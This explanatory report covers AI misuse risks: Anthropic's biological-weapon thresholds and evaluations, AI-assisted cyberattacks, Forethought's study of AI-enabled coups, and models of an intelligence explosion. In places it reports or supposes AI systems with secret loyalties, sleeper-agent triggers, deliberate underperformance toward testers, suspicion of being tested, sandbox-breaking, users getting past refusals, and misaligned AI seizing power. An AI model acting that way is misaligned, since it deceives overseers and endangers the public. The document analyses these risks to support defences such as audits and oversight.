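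Tests on computers have found larger effects. Zhang and colleagues had novices answer biology questions with and without AI, and the AI users were 4.16 times as accurate. The blogger thinkingaides points out in *Novice Uplift?* that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, so the novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The one task that directly tested abilities with both civilian and military uses also gave the noisiest results.

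### Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

AI companies test whether their models have reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced team working on a new weapon could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

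In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but concludes that it falls short of CB-2. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 passes CB-1, but applies the protections because the evidence is consistent with the model passing. It calls its CB-2 conclusion "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models.

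The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might reach CB-2 came from an exercise in planning how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant disease specialists and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using AI. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. The teams finished in 16 hours, and outside graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The result suggests that AI can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge in planning, but the teams did not produce working protection. With only three teams on each side, luck could also have produced this ranking even if specialists still had an advantage.

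Other tests exposed weaknesses that would matter a lot in a real weapons project. Expert testers found that Mythos 5 made arithmetic errors and struggled to propose anything beyond the published literature. It also presented numbers with the same confidence whether it had looked them up or invented them, and users had to redo the calculation to tell which. Anthropic concluded that the model was too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors to replace most world-class experts. But it thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts and materially increase their chances of success.

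That last finding is important because Anthropic had changed the test. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of a model released in May 2026, objected that the threshold had previously covered any significant help to people developing new weapons and now covered only help that replaces rare experts. He called the new threshold strictly harder to reach and therefore a weakening of Anthropic's policy. A model that materially improves an expert team's chances would seem to meet the older description. Anthropic was open about the revision, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the updated threshold. The company also added new biology filters to the public version of Mythos 5, even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2.

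The verdicts have not changed since then, although the models have improved. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, "with some uncertainty". In September it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. It reported in the model's *System Card* (2026) that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2.

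Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again judged it to be below CB-2. In one exercise, experts wrote scientific plans with the model's help, and graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the verdict but complains that Anthropic has not explained what score would have changed it. He fears that a series of modest improvements could make a model dangerous without any single test making this obvious.

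### Known attempts

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). There were five cases, and some users got around the model's restrictions after it refused their first requests. Their intentions are hard to know. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian.

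Digi24 also describes a 2025 case in India in which police investigated a doctor and several others over an alleged plot to make a poison. The suspects had used chatbots to look for information, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

The people Anthropic blocked were trained researchers, and one of the Indian suspects was a physician, so neither case closely resembles Amodei's disturbed loner. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, told The Guardian that AI amplifies the expertise such people already have rather than removing the need for it. If she is right, the more immediate danger comes from organisations that already have laboratories and staff, which the trial with novices did not examine. However, a handful of detected cases is weak evidence about who else is trying, and companies cannot monitor people who download a model and run it privately.

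### Cyberattacks

So far, AI has helped attackers more with hacking than with laboratory work. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its model in an espionage campaign. Amodei writes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, including for state-sponsored espionage, and he expects them to become the main form of cyberattack. The campaign is evidence that real attackers will use AI for serious work. It is weaker evidence that they will use it to cause a catastrophe, because spies want information and usually have no interest in mass destruction.

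Developers' test results have become more worrying since then. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" for cyber capabilities, the level above "High" in its framework. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a log of changes to company documents, dates *Path to Astra* to 1 September 2026. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, although the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in its system card. These statements do not show which company's model is more dangerous, because each company uses its own tests and wording.

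The abilities that help an attacker also help a defender. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 publicly known software flaws, and it rediscovered 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mozilla had spent the year using successive Claude models to find and repair flaws in its Firefox browser. One of its engineers said that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs, but also that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had found. So even after the earlier repairs, an attacker with a better model could still have found many flaws.

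Amodei worries less about cyberattacks than about biology because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have some hope of keeping up. The first reason holds for most cyberattacks, but it is less reassuring for an attack on a hospital network or a power grid in winter.

### Materials and defences

Making a weapon takes materials and a laboratory as well as knowledge. Hong and colleagues left out the work of obtaining the materials and setting up the laboratory, so an attacker would face obstacles that their participants did not. Experts interviewed by Australia's public broadcaster put the cost of equipment and materials at tens of thousands of dollars, according to *AI让生物武器更易研发*, an article in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao. That is about the price of a new car, so it would stop only some people.

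Companies that make DNA to order could also stop an attacker by screening their orders. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote in January 2026, no US federal rule required suppliers to screen orders. The government has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to an item in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Amodei supports screening as an addition to safeguards on AI, not a replacement for them.

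Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but it mostly can't stop a state programme, which other countries have to deter, according to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). The analysts propose nine layers of defence to cover both. Anthropic also thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined effort could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the model's weights. Restricting access to powerful models can protect against terrorists, but it also leaves more power with the few who keep access.

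Some people hope that AI will strengthen defence faster than attack. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* puts its funding at £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei favours such work, along with better air purification and early detection of outbreaks, but expects its effect to be limited for now. A contagious disease spreads by itself, while a government has to detect it, develop a vaccine and deliver the vaccine to millions of people.

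### Companies testing their own products

Most of the evidence about the newest models comes from the companies that sell them. A company that finds its model too dangerous may have to delay or restrict it, so companies have a reason to prefer findings of low risk. Even the Hong trial received some funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, although its funders had no authority over the design and the researchers registered their plan in advance.

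*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's August risk report revealed an eleven-month gap in the company's biological safeguards and downgraded a verdict from February. Publishing these embarrassing findings counts in favour of the company's honesty, but the February verdict had been too favourable, which is a reason for caution about its safety claims.

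Outside testing would help. MCNAIR's review of the decision on Mythos 5.1 urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger trials with people, and commission independent assessments of the risk. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the evaluation organisations METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. However, a model may suspect that it is being tested, which is a problem for outsiders and Anthropic's own staff alike. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

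## Coups enabled by AI: the 2025 report and its critics

Restricting dangerous AI abilities to a few trusted people helps against terrorists, but it doesn't help if one of those people wants to seize power. The most detailed study of that danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of AI more capable than people. The report focuses mainly on heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and argues that such a person could seize power even in an established democracy.

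The 2025 report starts, as Amodei does, from the fact that rulers depend on people who can refuse orders. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and AI systems could do their jobs without refusing.

### How coups succeed without AI

Davidson described two kinds of ordinary coup to Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers use troops to seize power suddenly. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a head of state gradually removes the checks on their own power, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century but was considered authoritarian by many observers by 2020. An executive coup has no clear starting date, so people may not agree that one is happening until it is nearly complete.

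Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups by soldiers or other elites between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions. Davidson uses the thesis of Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain to Filan how a small part of an army can overthrow a government that most of the army prefers. Few soldiers want to fight their compatriots, so in a crisis most of them side with whoever they think will win.

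Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. They capture radio stations and announce victory, then occupy important buildings to make the claim believable. Some gather senior commanders, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait for objections. If nobody speaks, each commander takes the others' silence for agreement.

Suppose an army has 100 units, and each will join a coup only if it expects more than half of the others to join. The coup will fail if they all expect it to fail and succeed if they all expect it to succeed, whatever the soldiers privately want. By convincingly taking the capital, ten units may persuade the other 90 that the coup will succeed.

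This account also helps explain why mature democracies so rarely have military coups. Their soldiers are mostly loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too, so a general who announced a coup on the radio would convince few of them. Taking power also doesn't guarantee keeping it. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave power back because many parts of society were unhappy with how it governed.

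### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

Forethought's argument concerns AI much more advanced than anything that existed in 2025. This AI would surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and it could control robots that replace soldiers. Forethought calculates that one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030 if each copy used computation as efficiently as a human brain. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. This calculation depends heavily on the efficiency assumption, and the report acknowledges broad disagreement about when, or whether, AI will surpass experts.

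Such AI could be *singularly loyal*, obeying one leader above all else. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, a military buys robots to replace soldiers because of tension with a rival country. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. In the rush, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots would then carry out an illegal order in some situations.

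Better instructions are hard to write, because laws are often ambiguous and leaders have some legitimate authority. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law requires. Davidson told Filan he could not be confident that US law forbids a robot army loyal to the president. He thinks such an army would violate the intent of the Constitution, which limits the president's control of the military, but the framers did not have robots in mind.

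Someone could also deliberately give an AI system a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. The head of an AI company would be in the best position to do this. In 2025 it would have taken a lot of technical work, and a colleague would probably have noticed. But if AI systems replaced the company's engineers, the head could order those systems to make the next model secretly loyal. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and one of these might eventually help to design weapons, so inspections would have to begin before the weapons were finished.

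Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular cue appears and then pursue a different goal. They show that models can have hidden dispositions, but according to Forethought, the deception that developers could train into models in 2025 was basic and easy to discover. Davidson thinks a company head would also have to worry about being discovered long afterward, because if anyone had kept a copy of the model, a better test invented five years later could expose the plot.

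Davidson also told Filan that a general-purpose model would probably not control every drone directly. It would have to help design hundreds of different military systems and keep a hidden way to control them all, while contractors who already worry about foreign spies reviewed the designs. He accepts that this might be impossible. Creating a secretly loyal army would therefore be much harder than giving a chatbot a secret loyalty, and the possibility of such an army is the most speculative part of the report.

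The remaining risk factor is *exclusive access* to AI that is much better than anyone else's at skills useful for a coup. If everyone had equally good AI, other people could use theirs to stop the plotter. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to fall as costs rise, and thinks a government might merge them for security reasons. Automated AI research might also give one project a lead that others cannot close. Within a project, the most dangerous abilities will probably be off limits to most staff, but a chief executive could demand unrestricted access, as could a head of state citing national security.

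Anthropic's handling of its first Claude Mythos model in 2026 was a mild version of this. The company considered the model too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking abilities. It gave access to its own staff, some outside customers and a group of partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. This was a sensible protection against hackers, but it also let one private company decide who could use the model to defend themselves.

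Each risk factor makes the others worse. A head of state with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems adopted throughout the military. An AI system with a secret loyalty could help the person it secretly serves as well as it can, while deliberately underperforming for everyone else, including its testers.

### Three routes to power

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes coups that use the existing military, coups that use a privately built force, and coups in which an elected leader removes checks and balances.

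The military route works only if the army has already automated part of its forces. A plotter might control the machines through their official chain of command, through a secret loyalty built into them, or by hacking many of them at once. Hacking would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the systems, because they might share weaknesses.

The plotter wouldn't need to control all 100 units. If ten were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 were AI systems that did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the ten would win without persuading anyone. Davidson makes this point to Filan with the same proportions. In this case, a rule that military AI should stay out of politics would favour whoever moved first.

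A private force could stage a coup even if the army had automated nothing. Building an army has always taken a long time and many people, which makes it hard to hide. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its AI research and then all its other work, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories staffed by robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make thousands of small drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital. Until then the factories would have looked like ordinary industry, so Forethought wants governments to monitor what factories could make as well as what they do make. This route requires more advanced technology than the others, and a government that lets one company grow that large before acting.

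There is little precedent for a company seizing a powerful state. Davidson mentions the "banana republics", where rich US companies interfered in much poorer countries and a fruit company arranged a military coup. He knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take over a country. Soldiers have to operate the weapons, and a military buys from several manufacturers. Autonomous weapons from a single dominant AI company would remove both obstacles.

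Taking power through elected office has more recent precedent, since leaders have dismantled democracies without AI. Davidson gives Hungary as an example of a country where checks on the government have weakened. AI could speed this up. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, and cheap AI labour would let a leader watch more people and prosecute opponents selectively. Loyal AI systems could replace officials who might refuse orders or leak information, including those who run elections. Governments might also come to depend more on taxes from AI companies than from citizens, which would give leaders less reason to keep citizens prosperous. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil or minerals.

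Forethought also imagines a leader winning landslides with superhumanly persuasive messages. Davidson gave Filan weak evidence for this. He cited from memory a University of Zurich experiment in which AI systems argued with people on a Reddit forum and were extremely persuasive, but Filan understood that the study would not be published because it had broken the forum's rules. Davidson expects AI to become good at political strategy later than at persuasion, because developers have no quick way to give a model feedback on whether a plan for a whole society worked.

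AI might also help with a traditional military coup. In another scenario, most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support. This would serve the same purpose as capturing a radio station, and it might work better because each officer would hear the claim from an adviser they trusted.

### Project Prometheus

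One of Forethought's scenarios combines all three risk factors. In 2030 the US government merges the country's leading AI development into one programme, Project Prometheus, under a fictional director, Nathan Reeves. He has very broad authority, and the government has removed the rival companies that could have checked his work.

Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. This probably speeds up the project, but it also removes the people most likely to notice and report wrongdoing. He then begins to fear that defence officials will turn his technology into a weapon. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.

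Outside testers examine the new systems and find nothing, because Prometheus is too far ahead for them to know what to look for. The military then installs Prometheus's AI in its drones, tanks and communication networks. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with another country, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. The generals object, but they no longer command any forces that could stop him.

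The robots appear outside the White House only after each institution has given up its ability to refuse. Most of those decisions had an ordinary justification, such as security or speed, and Reeves may not have wanted to rule the country when he accepted the job. The story also leaves open whose idea the coup was, because his adviser proposed the secret loyalty and Reeves could not independently check whether the adviser was serving him or itself.

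### The same steps with a human aim

The argument closely resembles the usual argument about AI takeover.

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

Because of the change in the second step, a sceptic does not need to accept a theory of machine motives to worry about coups. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems will want power, but everybody knows that some people do. Such a person would still have to gain control of the AI and go through with an extreme crime, and fear of prison or a loss of nerve could stop them.

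Alignment also matters differently for coups, because a plotter needs AI systems that obey. Filan raised this problem, but Davidson mostly disagreed that alignment research makes coups more likely. A president who wrongly believed that a robot army was obedient could still use it to stage a coup, and would then lose control to the machines. In Davidson's view, alignment research increases the risk of a coup mainly if people would otherwise have known that alignment was unsolved, because few leaders would hand an army to AI they knew was unreliable.

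An AI system can hide a bad motive more easily with human help. A misaligned system would have to work out on its own how to pass tests it had never seen, whereas a company head might know the tests in advance and could assign a million AI systems to training a model to pass them. Davidson told Filan that he therefore expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI systems can scheme successfully on their own. A test that catches accidental misalignment might miss a loyalty designed to pass it.

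The two threats also require somewhat different monitoring. A company worried about an AI takeover looks for AI systems running where nobody authorised them. A plotter at the top of the company can authorise whatever they like, so outsiders also need to know what the approved systems are doing.

### How likely and how neglected

Davidson told Filan that AI-enabled coups may be second only to AI takeover in importance. He thinks an additional researcher's time would be better spent on coups, because so few people work on them. He says many researchers study misalignment that arises by accident, but very few study how to detect a loyalty that someone has deliberately hidden in an AI system.

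He also ranks coups above AI-assisted bioterrorism and cyberattacks, although he said he had not thought about the comparison in depth. He argues that very few people want to kill everyone, and most powerful people have an interest in stopping them, whereas many people want more power and some of them will control advanced AI without having to steal it. A ruler with loyal AI could also stay in power for a very long time. This is a reasonable argument that more people might attempt a coup, but a weaker argument that a coup would do more harm, because a single successful biological attack could kill millions of people even if it did not end civilisation.

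When asked, Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He gives AI takeover roughly the same probability. He reasoned that some of the necessary conditions are likely, such as a few companies developing superhuman AI, but that perhaps two steps, a leader deciding to do something outrageous and the plan working, have about a 40% chance each. Multiplying them gives 16%, which he treated as in the same range as 10%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, since either a company or a president could stage a coup.

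The number is best read as meaning that the risk is neither negligible nor close to certain. There is no record of similar cases from which to estimate either step, and changing each 40% to 20% would reduce the product to 4%.

The risk varies by country. Davidson considers China and Russia very vulnerable, because their leaders have already removed many of the checks that an executive coup would have to overcome. He considers the US case the most important. One reason, according to Forethought, is that if AI development were fast enough, the country leading it might come to dominate all the others, so whoever seized that country could end up controlling much of the world.

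### Rules, audits and rival suppliers

Forethought proposes that AI developers write rules against helping with coups into their *model specs*, the documents that describe how their models should behave. These rules would tell models to follow the law and refuse to insert secret loyalties into other models. Forethought also wants similar rules in contracts with governments, because neither side can change a contract alone. To prevent any single person from commanding enough military machines to stage a coup, it suggests that different groups of machines report to different officers, or that large operations need approval from several people.

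Filan questioned the rule that AI systems should follow the law. He pointed out that the United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally, and asked whether perfectly law-abiding machines would make such a change impossible. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. He added that no option is neutral, because the design of an automated army will already determine what it does if, for example, California declares independence.

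Someone also has to interpret the law. Forethought considers having AI systems defer to a committee or a supreme court, but AI soldiers that always obeyed a court would let the judges stage a coup. Forethought prefers to test models in advance on an enormous number of strange cases, though it doesn't claim to have a rule that settles them all.

Written rules are not enough, because someone might train a model to appear obedient. Forethought recommends *alignment audits*, which investigate whether a model has hidden objectives. Auditors would need to see the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code that produced it. Developers should also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that anyone can later check whether somebody has altered it. Unusually, security has to hold against the company's own executives, who normally decide how much security there is.

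Some developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models that lack most safeguards, and these would be especially useful to someone plotting a coup. In *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the report, one participant asked why companies train such versions at all. Someone replied that companies could plausibly do without them and make special versions for safety tests only when needed.

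Governments could protect themselves further by buying from several suppliers. Davidson suggested to Filan that one company's AI might control a robot while another company's AI could shut it down. The two companies could also inspect each other's models for secret loyalties. This works only if the suppliers are independent. Five drone manufacturers would offer little protection if they all used the same AI model to design their products.

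Forethought also wants developers to share powerful abilities widely enough that no small group has them alone. This conflicts with preventing catastrophic misuse, because an ability that many people can use is easy for a terrorist to obtain. Forethought's compromise is to share strategic advice broadly, give hacking tools first to those who defend critical systems, and keep weapons research restricted and supervised by several government bodies. A few hundred supervised users might be too many for a plotter to control while still being few enough to keep terrorists out, although the report doesn't calculate the right number.

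A single national AI project would involve the same conflict. It might reduce dangerous competition and better protect its models from theft, but no rivals could check its work. Forethought advises against centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Davidson thinks a very well designed project could be safer than the situation in 2025, when few rules constrained companies or presidents, but he expects several regulated projects to be safer still.

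One objection is that a leader strong enough to stage a coup could abolish these protections first. Forethought accepts that this could happen but argues that many people who would take power if it were easy would not work for years to remove obstacles, so modest protections could prevent many attempts. Leaders also can't be sure who will end up in a position to seize power, so each has a reason to support limits on everyone.

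A commenter in the *AI-enabled coups* discussion was less hopeful about leaders, saying that those who fear a coup may respond by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies or by racing harder against foreign rivals. Another participant replied that this strategy can work for only one group, so most people would do better to cooperate. That is true, but the first commenter noted that both superpowers supported unreliable dictators during the Cold War.

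### Whether a coup would prevent an AI takeover

One argument in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* was that working to prevent a human takeover is worthwhile because so few people do it, even if a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. One participant replied that the same figure could support the opposite conclusion. Suppose an AI takeover destroys all the value of the future and a human takeover destroys 10% of it. If a human takeover ended the competition that makes AI dangerous, and so prevented an AI takeover, it would be the better outcome whenever the chance of an AI takeover was otherwise above 10%.

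The reply was that a coup leader has to trust the AI. Most people would oppose the plot, so the leader could not rely on human staff to supervise it. Anyone who lets AI seize power on their behalf therefore makes it very easy for the AI to keep that power. If the leader remains in charge, the AI was probably obedient all along, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. The coup would then mostly have replaced a future in which nobody took over.

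Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an AI takeover counts as a 100% loss and a human takeover as a 10% loss. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the AI has aims of its own, and that normal human supervision would stop it in half of those cases. Without a coup, the chance of an AI takeover is 10%, and so is the expected loss. A guaranteed human takeover would also mean a 10% loss, so by the original argument the two are equally bad. But if a plotter removes the supervision, the AI takes over in 20% of cases and the plotter rules in the other 80%. The expected loss is then 20% plus a tenth of 80%, or 28%, almost three times the loss without a coup.

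Another participant doubted that a successful coup would be strong evidence that the AI was obedient. A misaligned system might leave the human ruler in place for years because a human leader was useful in dealing with other countries. People would call this a human takeover until the AI no longer needed the ruler. The international race might also continue. And if a coup succeeded in the United States, it would suggest that people had neglected basic precautions, such as audits and good security, that also protect against misaligned AI.

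This danger might discourage some plotters, but only those who take misalignment seriously. Filan argued that a company head who had given a model a secret loyalty should worry that the model was also secretly loyal to itself. He argued that even a 5% chance of this would not be worth the risk for someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced, because a company about to release the model anyway would already have accepted a similar risk. He conceded that a plotter would probably have to spread the model through the military faster than a cautious company would.

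Most of the proposed defences would help against both human takeover and takeover by misaligned AI. Audits can find a hidden aim whether a person put it there or it arose by accident, and protection against tampering stops both executives and AI systems from altering the next model. Limits on human ambition would also make it harder for a misaligned AI system to gain influence by offering power to greedy people. A centralised project is the main exception. One participant in the *AI-enabled coups* discussion guessed that it would raise the risk of a human takeover and lower the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI.

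None of these measures would do much for people outside the country that controls the AI. A commenter pointed out that a government could avoid a coup and still leave most of humanity without a say, and suggested that only control by the United Nations might be acceptable. Davidson is more optimistic about a United States that remains democratic. He told Filan that many influential Americans value trade and foreign allies, and that competing US companies would sell AI abroad at lower prices than a dictator would allow.

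## An uncontrolled intelligence explosion: the 2026 paper on automated AI research

Several of Forethought's coup scenarios depend on one AI project using AI systems to do its research and thereby getting so far ahead that nobody can catch up. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind.

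The philosopher Toby Ord quotes the passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and points out that the argument relies on repetition. The first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and each is better at design than the one before.

But each machine could improve on its designer without causing an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that scores 10 points higher on some scale of ability, and each later gain is half the one before. The total gain would never reach 20 points. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They say it may not happen if ideas become harder to find, or if research runs short of something other than intelligence, such as computing power.

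### What would count as an explosion

Researchers use "intelligence explosion" for different events. Some mean years of AI progress happening in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it mathematically as AI capabilities going to infinity in a finite time. A 2023 survey of machine learning researchers covered something closer to a technology explosion, in which technological progress in general becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53% of respondents thought this was at least 50% likely.

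"Recursive self-improvement" is an even looser term. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill explain in a note published by the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for AI that improves itself without human help, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. A company that doubles its pace by buying twice as many chips has not achieved it.

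### The loop

The paper with the best-known signatories is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). R&D is research and development. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder; and Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on coups. Those from AI companies signed in a personal capacity, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

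Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop. As AI systems get better at research, they add to the research workforce. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which add to the workforce again.

The paper focuses on software, which includes algorithms, training data and the code that runs experiments. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, but a better chip usually takes years to manufacture and install. The paper therefore examines whether software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion while the stock of chips stays roughly constant.

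Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce from the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, that AI models could generate. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research ability, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours, or roughly one working day for a person. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies now employ only thousands of researchers.

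This estimate assumes that an expert-level model would cost no more to run than current ones. It also assumes that the company would devote all of its text-generation capacity to research, leaving none for paying customers. With a tenth of that capacity, the company would still have 2 million AI researchers by the central estimate, so automation could vastly enlarge its workforce even if most of the capacity went to customers.

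### The growth equation

A larger workforce speeds up progress only if new ideas don't become harder to find even faster. Economists express this with an equation for the growth rate of technology, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI software:

g = a · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of software quality, S is the amount of research effort, A is the current quality of the software, and a is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast once the software is twice as good.

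Under full automation, S rises with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing S with a multiple of A turns the equation into g = c · A^(λ−β), where c is another constant. If λ is greater than β, progress gets faster as the software improves.

The ratio λ/β is called the *returns to research effort*, or r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1.

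The further r exceeds 1, the faster progress accelerates. If β is 1, the growth rate is proportional to A^(r−1), so software must improve by a factor of 10^(1/(r−1)) to make progress ten times as fast. The times below assume, as Chan and colleagues do, that software quality doubles in the first 4.5 months.

| Returns to research effort (r) | Software gain needed for a tenfold pace | Time needed |
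|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 13-fold | About 9 months |
| 1.5 | 100-fold | About 14 months |
| 1.2 | 100,000-fold | About 31 months |
| 1.0 | Pace stays the same | Never |
| 0.8 | Pace falls to 40% after a 100-fold gain | Never |

A 100-fold gain has a precedent. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A 100,000-fold gain is well beyond that. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are. If r is 1.2, software might reach those limits well before progress becomes ten times faster.

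### A year's progress in five weeks

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate is proportional to A^0.39. Each time software quality doubles, progress becomes about 31% faster, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last. After about 8.5 doublings, the pace is ten times the original. Chan and colleagues calculate that this would take about 17 months from full automation, after which AI would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

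An average λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues say that researchers may duplicate each other's work. In the standard model as Ord presents it, λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and r stays at its average of about 1.39, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast, so this correction alone would delay the result by only half a year.

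The uncertainty about r matters much more. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which the loop would fade.

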